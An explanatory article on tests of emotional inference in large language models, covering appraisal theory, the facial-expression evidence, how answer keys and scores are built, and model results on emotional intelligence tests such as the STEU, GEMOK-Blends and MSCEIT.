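# Do large language models understand emotion? What tests of emotional inference show

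## How does inferring an emotion differ from detecting sentiment or reading a face?

Emotional inference is working out what a person feels from what happened to them, what they wanted, what they believed and how they saw the event. People often do this with no outward sign of the feeling to go on. Anyone who hears that a colleague has lost a promotion to a rival can make a fair guess at the colleague's mood. In recent years psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do the same. They usually give the model a vignette, a short written story about a person, and ask what that person feels or why.

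Software that deals with emotion is much older than large language models, but most of it does one of two simpler tasks, sentiment analysis or emotion recognition. Both are easy to confuse with emotional inference because all three can produce the same kind of one-word answer.

### One message, three tasks

Sentiment analysis sorts a text into positive, negative or neutral. Emotion recognition assigns a more specific label, such as anger or joy, from cues in the words of a text, the movements of a face or the tone of a voice. Emotional inference starts from the person's situation and may not need such cues.

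An example from *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference. Amy, a high school student, hopes to go to the state college nearby, while her parents would prefer a private one that teaches the liberal arts. The private college admits her and the state college turns her down. Suppose (this part is not in the paper) that Amy then texts a friend: "Got into the private one! Mom and Dad are over the moon." A sentiment program would mark the message as positive. An emotion recognition program would probably answer "joy", since "over the moon" is a strong cue, and a program reading her face might give the same answer if she smiled at dinner. A friend who knows which college she wanted would infer from her goal and the outcome that she is disappointed, though nothing in the message suggests it.

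Gandhi and colleagues describe recognition tasks as perception because the program tries to recover a label from the stimulus alone. Ong, Soh and colleagues made the same distinction a few years earlier in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* (2019). In their view, machine learning models that recognised emotions well still could not explain a feeling, identify what would have changed it, or use knowledge of the context. They were writing about the pattern-recognition systems of the 2010s, and newer tests are designed in large part to find out whether the criticism also applies to today's language models.

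In text, the line between inferring emotion and detecting sentiment is less clear than Amy's message suggests. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, point out that emotion recognition datasets typically contain overt cues, so a model that answers correctly may only be picking up on emotional words. If a story mentions that Amy "trudged home in tears", we learn almost nothing from a correct answer of "sad" about how the model reached it. A test of inference therefore has to keep such words out of the story, or keep the event the same and change something about the person, so that a reader must consider the person to infer how the emotion changes.

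The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data", such as facial images, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A program that infers feelings from what someone wrote therefore falls outside the definition. The Commission's guidelines also exclude written text from the Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

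### Appraisal: why one event produces different feelings

Most research on emotional inference rests on appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories in which emotions come from a person's evaluation, or appraisal, of an event and not from the event itself. Psychologists break appraisals down into appraisal dimensions, the separate aspects on which people evaluate an event.

Amy's story shows two of these dimensions at work. Goal congruence is whether the outcome fits what she wants. If one sentence of the story changes, so that Amy now hopes for the private college, the same two letters bring good news. Perceived control is whether she thinks she could influence the result. In one version of the story Amy believes that she can affect the admission decision, and in another she believes that the process is mostly random. Gandhi and colleagues combined the two dimensions and, before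 they asked any human participants, assigned an emotion to each combination from theory:

- She gets what she wanted and believes she had control: joyful.
- She gets what she wanted and believes she had no control: grateful.
- She misses what she wanted and believes she had control: frustrated.
- She misses what she wanted and believes she had no control: disappointed.

A person who thinks luck or other people's goodwill decided the outcome has something or someone to be grateful to, while a person who thinks their own application decided it may blame the application. But the emotion labels are not sharply separated. The same paper's running text describes Amy as "disappointed" when she is rejected and believes she had control, although its own scheme gives "frustrated", and elsewhere it suggests "regret". Other beliefs also affect the emotion. Gandhi and colleagues write that if Amy were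 sure of getting in on a second try, she would be less disappointed and would feel motivated to apply again.

Researchers differ on how many dimensions there are. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test items) for language models, uses five core dimensions: relevance, certainty, congruence, control and accountability. Gandhi and colleagues add safety and expectedness, and Yeo and Jaidka add fairness. The table shows which emotions each dimension helps to tell apart. Its entries for relevance and certainty follow the usual account in appraisal theory, and the rest come from Gandhi and colleagues and from Yeo and Jaidka.

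| Appraisal dimension | What the person evaluates | Emotions it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does this matter to me? | Any strong feeling from indifference |
| Goal congruence | Does it help or hinder what I want? | Joy from disappointment, and pleasant from unpleasant feelings generally |
| Control | Could I influence it? | Frustration from disappointment; joy from gratitude |
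| Accountability and fairness | Who is responsible, and did they act justly? | Anger from guilt; gratitude from relief |
| Certainty | Is the outcome settled? | Sadness from fear; joy from hope |
| Expectedness | Did I see it coming? | Resignation from devastation; relief from surprise |
| Safety | Am I out of danger? | Relief from resignation; surprise from devastation |

A single appraisal dimension rarely determines which emotion a person feels. According to Yeo and Jaidka, anger usually requires three appraisals together: that the event blocks the person's goals, that someone else is responsible, and that the event is unfair. An observer who knows only that a student got a poor exam grade will guess that the student is sad. Anger becomes more likely if the student thinks the examiner marked the paper carelessly, and guilt becomes more likely if the student skipped revision to go to a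 party. Gandhi and colleagues cite a meta-analytic review by Gerard Yeo and Desmond Ong that identified 47 appraisal dimensions, many more than the table lists, and related them to 63 emotions and similar states.

### Running the chain forwards and backwards

Appraisal theory describes how emotions arise in the person who has them. To infer what someone else feels, an observer has to appraise the event from that person's point of view. Ong and colleagues call this "third-person appraisal". Psychologists call the wider ability to reason about other people's emotions "affective cognition".

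Saxe and Houlihan (2017), in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind*, describe affective cognition as reasoning over a causal chain. (Theory of mind is people's everyday understanding of what others think and want.) In the observer's model of another person, the person appraises an event in light of their goals, beliefs, values and costs, the appraisal causes an emotion, and the emotion causes expressions that others can observe. The observer can predict the emotion from the event, which is forward inference. The observer can also work back to the causes from the expression, or from the emotion if it is known, which Saxe and Houlihan call inverse inference.

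Both directions fit a simple piece of probability theory. Forward inference estimates P(emotion | outcome, goal), the probability of each emotion given what happened and what the person wanted. Backward inference turns this around with Bayes' rule. If Amy's preference has no influence on which college admits her, then

P(goal | emotion, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | outcome, goal) × P(goal)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose that a friend has listened mostly to Amy's parents and so puts only a 30% chance on Amy wanting the state college. The friend learns that the private college took her and the state college did not, and also that she is disappointed. Say that disappointment has an 80% chance if she wanted the state college and a 10% chance if she wanted the private one. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The two products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the friend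 should now be about 77% confident that Amy wanted the state college. One observed emotion has overturned what the parents told everybody.

People seem to reason in roughly this way, at least in simple settings. Ong and colleagues describe experiments in which participants judged how someone playing a gamble felt, sometimes with a facial expression or remark from the player as extra evidence. The predictions of a Bayesian model tracked their judgments. In an example from Saxe and Houlihan, participants read that Grace puts white powder in another girl's coffee, that the powder turns out to be poison, and that the girl dies. When Grace smiles, participants infer that she knew about the poison and wanted the girl dead. A rudimentary version of this ability appears by ten months, when infants seem surprised if a character reaches its goal and then cries.

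Forward inference can be very specific. Saxe and Houlihan give the example of an early riser's smugness, taken from a novel. A glance at a friend's face and posture might reveal a calm, pleasant mood, but to call it smugness an observer needs to know that she chose to get up early and used the extra hours well. But forward inference is also prone to systematic error, because people assume that others share their desires and values and underestimate how well others cope with setbacks. Inference from expressions is vaguer but, in Saxe and Houlihan's view, less biased. The two work well together. Someone who knows only that a friend has just asked his crush on a first date can predict two very different moods, and even a poor view of his face may be enough to show which is right.

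In 2017, computer models could do only part of the inference from an event to an emotion. Saxe and Houlihan report on a model that received human ratings of 25 appraisal features for 6,000 real-life events and chose the correct emotion out of 14 for 51% of them. Another received human ratings of 38 appraisals for 200 short stories and chose the correct label out of 20 for 57%. Random guessing would give 7% and 5%, and even people who took the second test chose the intended label only 63% of the time. But people had already done arguably the hardest step for both models, getting from the story to the appraisals, and Saxe and Houlihan acknowledged that the models did not capture it. A language model receives only the story, so it has to do that step itself or find some way around it.

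### Why a face alone is weak evidence

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that facial expressions are far too inconsistent for anyone to read an emotion off the face, though many people would expect the face to be a better guide to a feeling than any reasoning about circumstances. They reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and found that people do smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But in a meta-analysis they draw on, covering 47 studies with 3,599 participants, people made the predicted expression in only about 19% of emotional episodes on average, and the correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.32.

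Those figures concern how reliably an emotion produces its expected expression. An observer also needs to know how often the same expression appears without the emotion, and most studies do not report this. The available evidence looks discouraging. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies that looked for the "Duchenne" smile in judo fighters who had just won a match. This smile raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is often taken as a sign of real happiness. In the first study, only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, all while interacting with other people. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

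*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a new version of their meta-analysis, reported an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for full expressions and 0.23 when partial expressions also counted. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. The paper concluded that the six emotions do not reliably come with their predicted facial signals. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. It notes that the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and it argues that the meta-analysis left out relevant studies, such as those that compared the same person across different moments.

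Much of this disagreement seems to be about the standard of comparison. An effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and still be of little use for judging one person on one occasion. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in reported feeling account for about 9% of the differences in expression. The reply makes a reasonable case about where expressions come from, but Barrett and colleagues have the stronger argument about whether someone can tell what Amy feels from a photograph of her.

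Richer measurements may narrow the gap between reading a face and inferring an emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 study of 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, found that facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what participants reported feeling, many more than the traditional six categories. It also found very large individual differences in experience. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a 2025 review by Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, still describes the link between felt emotion and expression as "weak and variable", partly because people manage their faces for social reasons, such as smiling to hide anger at a boss.

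Dawel and colleagues also question what tests of emotion recognition measure. Two-thirds of the face perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used photographs from just four sources, and most of those photographs show people posing. A posed face has no feeling behind it that an answer could match, so a high score shows that the viewer gives the same label as other viewers. Context also changes the labels. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* reports that participants judged the emotion in actors' photographs differently when they could also read the detailed scenario the actor was responding to.

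Written stories avoid some of these difficulties because they can state the event and the person's goals outright. But people also control what they write about their feelings, and someone can hide as much behind "I'm fine" as behind a smile. And when the person in a vignette is invented, there is again no actual feeling to compare the answer with, so the test's author has to get the correct answers from somewhere else.

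## Who decides the right answer in a test of emotion?

Researchers have taken the answer keys for tests of emotional inference from four sources: a psychological theory, the judgment of experts or of the test's own authors, the majority view of ordinary readers, and the report of the person who had the emotion. The choice matters because the same reply to the same story can be right under one key and wrong under another.

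### Theory

The answer key for the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU), a test designed for people, comes from appraisal theory. In 36 of its 42 questions, the test-taker reads about a situation and picks one of five emotion words. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gives an example in which a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace. The options for Alfonso's feeling are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The correct answer is relief because the test is based on psychologist Ira Roseman's theory, in which people feel relief when something unwanted stops. Another question is nearly the same but more general, with an "unwanted situation" instead of the supervisor and no named person.

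MacCann developed the STEU for a doctoral thesis, *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence* (2006). Most tests of emotional intelligence at the time took their correct answers from group judgment. MacCann wanted scores with a clearer meaning and suspected that group scoring obscured how these tests related to one another and to intelligence tests. MacCann and Roberts presented the STEU in a journal article, *New Paradigms for Assessing Emotional Intelligence* (2008).

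A high score on the STEU shows that the test-taker knows which emotion word Roseman's theory assigns to each kind of situation. This is knowledge about people if the theory describes them well. But someone who has been in Alfonso's position might well answer "joy" and lose the mark. The test also depends a good deal on vocabulary, since some questions require a choice between words as close as "sad", "distressed" and "frustrated". Among the 207 psychology students in MacCann's first validation study, STEU scores correlated strongly with vocabulary test scores, so a language model's score may also partly reflect its vocabulary.

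### Experts and test authors

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote the multiple-choice questions for language models in *EmoBench* and decided the answers themselves. In one story, Susan gets a job offer after many rejections and starts crying. Her mother walks in and runs to embrace her. The question is what the mother feels. *EmoBench* counts "delight" as a mistake because the mother does not yet know about the offer.

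Four annotators agreed on each answer of this kind, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that the answers are objectively correct. I put less weight on this agreement than they do, because the reviewers seem to have checked answers that a colleague had already proposed, and it is easier to accept an answer than to arrive at the same one independently. For a separate set of questions about how best to handle an emotional situation, four annotators scored the options themselves. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.852 (this statistic corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees). But Sabour and colleagues could include only scenarios that all the annotators had experienced, which makes agreement more likely.

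Outside experts can disagree too. The answer key for the Situational Test of Emotion Management, a companion to the STEU about what to do in emotional situations, comes from a panel of experts. In one question, a junior employee accuses Teo of causing an equipment malfunction. Half the experts thought Teo should explain that it was not his fault, and half thought he should ignore the accusation. None chose "learn more about using the equipment", yet that option received the highest average score when experts rated each option separately. So the "expert answer" can depend on whether experts are asked to choose one option or rate them all.

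A high score against this kind of answer key shows that the model answers as the people whose judgments the key is based on would. It is evidence of something more only if there is reason to think those people judge emotions better than others do.

### The majority of readers

Gandhi and colleagues started with labels from theory, then replaced them with the most common human answer to each question. They collected answers from 567 people, about 20 for each question.

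Their reason was that the two keys differed, especially in the stories that varied whether an outcome was safe and whether the character expected it. For these stories, the theory's four labels were relieved, surprised, resigned and devastated, with "surprised" for someone who was unexpectedly safe and "resigned" for someone who had expected the bad outcome. These labels matched participants' choices 41.49% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 69.38% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%. Since the paper compares the labels with the majority's choices, a model that gave the theory's answer to every question would score 100% under one key and about 41% under the other. The gap may arise because readers call someone who is unexpectedly safe "relieved" and someone whose fears come true "devastated", and neither choice seems like a misunderstanding.

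The usual argument for a majority key is that emotion has no undisputed experts and few settled facts, so the shared judgment of many people is the best standard available. This seems reasonable for an invented character, since nobody can ask them how they feel. But the majority can be wrong. People tend to underestimate how well others cope with setbacks, and a model that made the same mistake would gain marks for it.

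Researchers also have to decide how to score answers against a consensus. In *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*, MacCann, Roberts and colleagues scored the same 102 people in five ways, all based on consensus. Suppose 11 of 20 readers call a character sad and 9 call her disappointed. Under mode scoring, a model that answers "sad" earns a full mark and one that answers "disappointed" earns nothing. Under proportion scoring, they earn 0.55 and 0.45, so "disappointed" scores nearly as well as the best answer.

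In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) defend a different approach for their own test. They prefer "veridical" scoring, in which the key records what is actually true, to keys based on expert consensus or a single theory. That works if a question is about emotions in general. For a question about how a fictional Amy or Alfonso feels, the closest thing to a fact is how most people in that position would feel, and the way to find out is to ask people who have been in it.

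### The person who had the emotion

*Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022) introduced crowd-enVENT, a collection of 6,600 short descriptions of real events, written by the people who experienced them. The researchers gave each writer an emotion, such as anger, and had them complete a sentence like "I felt anger when...". They then hid the emotion words in 1,200 of the texts and asked five readers per text to infer what the writer had felt. The correct answer is the emotion the researchers gave the writer.

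This design ties the answer key to a real person, but it also allows questions that no reader could answer reliably. One of the paper's examples is "I felt... when I passed the exam", and the possible answers include joy, pride and relief. Writers described passing tests so often for all three that the researchers eventually told new participants to choose other topics. A reader who answers "relief" when the writer was asked about pride has not reasoned badly, because the text does not show which emotion the writer was asked about. Writers might also have invented events to finish the task, and each could report only one emotion.

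CAREBench, the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. Its 1,000 writers described a recent event in about 95 words on average and chose every emotion that applied from ten positive and ten negative groups. They also rated how strongly they agreed with 22 statements about the event, such as "This situation is under my control". For 500 of the stories, five observers read only the story and answered the same questions on the writer's behalf.

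Readers often miss the emotions that writers report. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is based on 729 social media posts collected from 123 people, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Averaged over the categories, readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer found only 29% of the emotions that writers had reported, and 38% of the labels they chose matched the writer's. Readers who differed from the writer on at least two of these traits did slightly worse. This task is closer to emotion recognition than to inference from a story, but it still shows that an answer key based on writers' reports can differ from one based on readers' judgments.

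When the people who felt the emotions supply the correct answers, a high score is the most direct evidence that a model can tell what someone felt, or at least what they said they felt. But a low score is hard to interpret unless human readers have tried the same texts, because nobody knows in advance how much of the feeling the text reveals.

### How researchers turn answers into scores

For questions with one correct answer, the usual measure is accuracy, the percentage correct. It means little without the chance level, which is 25% for four options and 50% for two. In the stories by Gandhi and colleagues about goals and control, participants matched the majority 63.97% of the time when they inferred an emotion from four options, and 72.79% when they inferred from two options whether the character felt in control. Relative to chance, agreement was higher on the emotion questions, which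 covered 52% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement ((63.97 − 25) / 75), than on the control questions, which covered 46% ((72.79 − 50) / 50). Chance can also be far lower than the number of options suggests. In EmoBench, a model has to identify both the emotion and its cause to get a question right, and random guessing scores 2.62%.

Accuracy does not work well when a person can feel several emotions at once. Researchers then use F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct labels that the model found.

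F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a writer reports feeling sad, lonely and worried, and a model answers sad, worried, angry and guilty. Two of the model's four labels are correct, so its precision is 0.50. It found two of the three emotions the writer reported, so its recall is 0.67. Its F1 is 0.57.

There are three common ways to combine F1 over many stories. Example F1 is the average of the scores for each story. Micro F1 pools the labels from all the stories and calculates one score, so stories with many emotions count for more. Macro F1 calculates a score for each emotion and then averages those, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. For example, if eight stories are labeled "sad" and two "disgusted", a model that always answers "sad" has an example F1 and a micro F1 of 0.80. Its macro F1 is only 0.44, the average of 0.89 for sadness and zero for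 disgust.

In the study by Li and colleagues, macro F1 was 0.32 for readers who resembled the writer, 0.28 for readers who did not, and 0.40 for language models. The models' precision was 0.38, the same as that of the similar readers, but their recall was 0.50 against 0.29. The models scored higher than the similar readers because they found more of the writers' emotions, although each label they gave was no more likely to be right. Even careful human observers are far from perfect on such measures. In CAREBench, they reached an example F1 of 0.615 for positive emotions and 0.564 for negative ones.

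For ratings, such as how much control a person felt on a scale from 1 to 5, researchers use root mean square error (RMSE). They square the difference between each predicted and actual rating, average the squares and take the square root. If a writer gives three ratings of 5, 2 and 4 and a model predicts 4, 2 and 1, the errors are 1, 0 and 3. The squares average 10/3, so the RMSE is about 1.8 points. Lower is better, and one large error raises the RMSE more than several small errors that add up to the same amount. Sun and colleagues report a normalised version, which usually means the RMSE divided by the width of the scale. A scale from 1 to 5 has a width of 4, so the result here would be about 0.46.

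Each of these measures compares a model with one set of answers, whereas Wasserstein distance compares the model's whole spread of answers with the spread among people. It is the least movement that would turn one distribution into the other, counting both what share of the answers has to move and how far. If half of the readers rate a character's control at 1 and the other half at 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the average exactly, but every one of its answers would have to move two points, so the distance is 2. Gandhi and colleagues used this measure to test whether models could reproduce disagreement among people. They drew 20 answers per question from each model, at a setting that lets its answers vary, and used an even spread over all the options as the chance level. When the options are emotion words with no natural order, the distance also depends on how far apart the researcher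 decides the words are.

### What "exceeds human agreement" can mean

When a study reports that a model matched people better than people matched one another, the answer counted as correct is nearly always the one most people chose. Suppose a test has ten stories and 70% of people choose the majority answer on each. The average person then scores 70%. A model that matches the majority on eight stories scores 80% and appears to beat humans, though it misses two stories that most people get right.

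The model scored above the human average, which is fairly easy to do here. If people's choices on different stories are independent, about 38% of them would also match the majority on eight or more. A model that always gave the most typical answer would score 100%, and fewer than 3% of people would equal it. But that model need not be more perceptive than anyone else, because its answers simply lack the individual variation that lowers each person's score.

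Still, predicting the typical answer is a real skill, and Gandhi and colleagues describe their result in roughly this way, as predicting the modal judgment better than the average person did. This skill can also help in judging what real people feel. Suppose that each of the ten stories comes from a real writer, and that 70% of the writers felt what most readers chose while the other 30% felt one particular alternative. A model that always gives the majority answer would be right about 70% of the writers. A reader who picks the majority answer 70% of the time and the alternative otherwise, without being able to tell which writers are the exceptions, would be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The model is therefore a better guide to these writers than one reader is. But it would be wrong about every unusual writer, and to do better it would have to detect what makes those people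 different.

The score also shows little about where the model goes wrong. If 62.5% of people in the example chose the majority answer on eight stories and everyone agreed on the other two, the average person would still score 70%. A model could score 80% by matching the majority on the eight disputed stories, even if it failed the two that everyone else gets right, which most readers would find strange.

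Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three human coders classify political texts from 14 published studies. They found that models and people disagreed most on the texts that also divided the human coders. They point out that when a model departs from a human label, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the text may allow more than one reasonable reading. In a test of emotion, I would not worry much about a model that misses the majority answer mainly on stories that split readers. Misses on stories where nearly all readers agree are better evidence that the model has misunderstood something.

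The way researchers calculate the human score can also favour the model a little. Gandhi and colleagues compared each participant with the majority of the *other* participants, which is sensible because otherwise people would get credit for agreeing with themselves. But if 20 people split 7–7–6 over three answers, no participant's answer is the most popular among the other 19. All 20 people count as mismatches, while a model that gives one of the two leading answers has a good chance of a match. The effect should be small where readers mostly agree and larger for ambiguous stories.

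*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU? (2023)*, which critiques claims of superhuman performance on language tasks in general, recommends that researchers state how they calculated human performance and publish the individual answers. In the ten-story example, the average individual scores 70%, but a fresh group of 20 people who voted on each answer would score close to 100%. The model's 80% is therefore above human level if the benchmark is the average individual, but well below it if the benchmark is the group vote.

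## How do models score on emotional intelligence tests written for people?

Leading models have scored higher than the average person on most tests of ability emotional intelligence. These tests measure skill in understanding and managing emotions through tasks with scored answers, rather than through people's ratings of themselves. They suit research on language models because most of the questions are short written stories and hundreds of people have already answered them. The size of the models' lead depends heavily on which people the researchers choose for comparison, and on the tests of understanding it is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

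### The first results

*ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations* (Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the earliest experiments, run in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers used the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS), a set of 20 brief scenes. In one, a boss praises the test-taker's work. In another, a doctor phones to say that the test-taker's mother has died. People describe in their own words how they and the other person would feel. For ChatGPT, the researchers replaced "you" with "human", so that it described the feelings of two other people.

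ChatGPT scored 85 out of 100 in January and 98 in February. In a comparison group of 750 French people, men had averaged 56 and women 59. In a follow-up study, *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard both scored 97.

The LEAS has no list of right answers, so these scores are less decisive than they look. Scorers give low marks for mentioning only bodily sensations or impulses to act, higher marks for naming one emotion, and the highest for describing several emotions at once and distinguishing the two people's feelings. A long answer that names many feelings will therefore tend to do well. In the examples that Elyoseph and colleagues print, ChatGPT's answers were clearly longer in February than in January. In one scene, a new colleague invites someone on a doctor-prescribed diet to go for pizza. In January, ChatGPT described the person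 as torn between temptation and guilt. In February, it added that they might instead feel empowered and proud of refusing, so the answer named more emotions but was less definite about which ones the person would feel.

Elyoseph and colleagues also had two psychologists rate how well the answers fitted the scenes. The average rating was 9.76 out of 10, so the answers were sensible as well as wordy. Nobody rated the French participants' answers this way, so the comparison with people uses only the LEAS score.

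GPT-4's results on a broader test were much less even. Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024), in *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, used the Russian edition of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). The MSCEIT divides emotional intelligence into four branches: perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding them and managing them. The researchers left out the perceiving branch, which consists of pictures, because GPT-4 could not yet handle images well. They ran the rest three times. On a scale where the average person scores 100 and the standard deviation is 15, GPT-4's results were:

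- Understanding emotions: 124, 128 and 117.
- Managing emotions: 108, 103 and 110.
- Using emotions to help thinking: 85, 86 and 88.

The questions on using emotions involve choosing which feelings would help with a particular activity, or matching emotions to physical sensations. A person can answer these partly from memory of how an emotion felt, and descriptions in text are plausibly a poorer guide. GPT-4 also changed its answer between runs on 40% of these questions, compared with 22% for the test as a whole.

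Vzorin and colleagues looked at GPT-4's explanations for 25 of its answers about understanding emotions. Two psychologists classed the explanations for five of the 19 correct answers as meaningless, while two of the six wrong answers came with an explicit and logical argument. In one question, Maria is overcome with shame and begins to feel worthless, and the test-taker must choose what she felt next. GPT-4 chose "ashamed", the feeling she already had, and justified this mostly by paraphrasing the question. The sample is tiny, but it gives some reason not to treat a model's explanation as evidence of how it reached the answer.

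*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) also points to an uneven profile. It introduces FACET, a set of tests for language models that uses the same four branches as the MSCEIT.

### Six models on five tests

The often-quoted scores of 81% for models and 56% for people come from Schlegel and colleagues, who gave five published tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025.

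Two of the five tests measure understanding of emotions. One is the STEU, the theory-based test with the question about Alfonso and the unpleasant supervisor. In most of its questions, the test-taker reads about a situation and chooses the resulting emotion, but in six the test-taker is given the emotion and chooses its cause. In one of these, Quan is surprised while talking to his wife, and the test-taker chooses the most likely cause from five options.

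The other is the Geneva EMOtion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends). It has 20 longer stories, each about a person who feels two emotions together or one after the other, and the test-taker picks the pair. In one story, Rachel goes to see her favourite band with her best friends and feels like singing and dancing even before the concert begins. When the singer starts her favourite song, her heart beats faster, she closes her eyes, and she wishes the moment would never end. The options are happiness and pleasure; joy and happiness; joy and pride; pleasure and interest; and joy and sadness.

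Only part of this task is inferring emotion, and the rest is recognizing it. Each story includes several kinds of cue, such as bodily reactions, expressions and impulses to act, so Rachel's feelings are partly described. Much of the difficulty is in choosing between words that mean nearly the same thing. A good score on GEMOK-Blends is therefore evidence of detailed knowledge of which signs go with which emotion word, and somewhat weaker evidence that the test-taker could have worked out the feeling from the event alone.

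The remaining three tests are about what to do with an emotion once it is there:

- **Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), 44 questions.** The test-taker chooses the most effective action for someone in a difficult situation. Surbhi, for instance, has started a new job where nobody is particularly friendly, and could make an effort to talk to people, concentrate on the work, see friends outside work or leave.
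- **Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), Regulation subtest, 28 questions.** The test-taker imagines feeling a certain emotion at work and picks two of four thoughts. In one question, the boss complains about neglected projects just after the test-taker has completed an important one. Accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied counts as a helpful thought, and deciding that this boss is always unfair does not.
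- **GECo Management subtest, 20 questions.** The test-taker chooses how to respond to someone else's emotion. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The answer key comes from a theory of conflict management.

In the table, the "original sample" is the group from the studies that first validated each test, whose average Schlegel and colleagues used as the human score. The "new participants" are adults from the US and UK whom they recruited for the second half of their project. The random-guessing column follows from the number of options and the scoring rules.

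| Test | Random guessing | Original sample | New participants | Six models: average (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU (understanding) | 20% | 60% | 63% (short form) | 78% (72–85%) |
| GEMOK-Blends (understanding) | 20% | 67% | 68% | 85% (80–90%) |
| STEM (management) | 25% | 52% | 69% (short form) | 78% (75–83%) |
| GECo Regulation | 50% | 56% | 54% | 86% (78–92%) |
| GECo Management | 20% | 45% | 54% | 75% (67–85%) |
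| Average of the five | 27% | 56% | 62% | 81% (76–84%) |

Every model scored above both human averages on every test. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 did best overall, with 84% each. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared. The scores are therefore evidence that a language model can do well on such tests, but weaker evidence of how well today's models would do.

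The models averaged 82% on the two understanding tests and 80% on the three tests of regulation and management. The people in the original samples averaged 64% on understanding and only 51% on regulation and management. The models' lead was 18 points on the understanding tests and 25 points overall, so most of the overall lead comes from the regulation and management tests, which do not measure emotional inference.

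People score barely above chance on the GECo Regulation subtest. Choosing two thoughts at random earns 50% on average, because one helpful and one unhelpful thought gets half a mark. The original sample scored 56% and the new participants 54%. The scores are probably this low because people are instructed to choose what they *would* think, as university students seem unlikely to know almost nothing about which thoughts help. Someone who knows that brooding is unhelpful but would brood anyway loses marks for saying so, while a model can pick the two thoughts that sound constructive. In the GECo Management subtest, people also choose what they would most likely do. Models may outscore people on these two subtests partly because models choose the best response while people report their usual one.

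### How large is the lead over people?

Schlegel and colleagues compared models with people using t-tests, which estimate how easily a difference between two groups could arise by chance. All five gave p < 0.001. However, the calculations treat the 60 runs (six models, ten runs each) as 60 separate test-takers, when ten runs of one model are more like one person taking the same test ten times. DeepSeek V3, for example, scored exactly 90% on GEMOK-Blends in all ten runs. The six models were not very independent of one another either. They tended to get the same questions right and wrong, with an agreement of 0.88 across 105 questions, where 1 is perfect. The p-values are therefore weak evidence about language models in general. The finding that all six models beat the human average on all five tests is more informative.

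The models' average score on the STEU was about 1.4 standard deviations above the original sample's. If human scores follow a bell curve, that average is higher than the scores of about 92% of that sample. On GEMOK-Blends, the models led by one standard deviation, which puts them ahead of about 84% on the same assumption. These are strong results, though many people would do better.

The models' ranking also depends on which people they are compared with. The STEU's original sample of 200 Australian undergraduates averaged 60%. In *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence*, Austin (2010) gave the full test to 331 students at a British university, who averaged 28.46 out of 42, or 68%. ChatGPT-4's 72% would beat about two-thirds of these students, and ChatGPT-o1's 85% would beat about 97%. The models still lead, but by an average of 10 points instead of 18.

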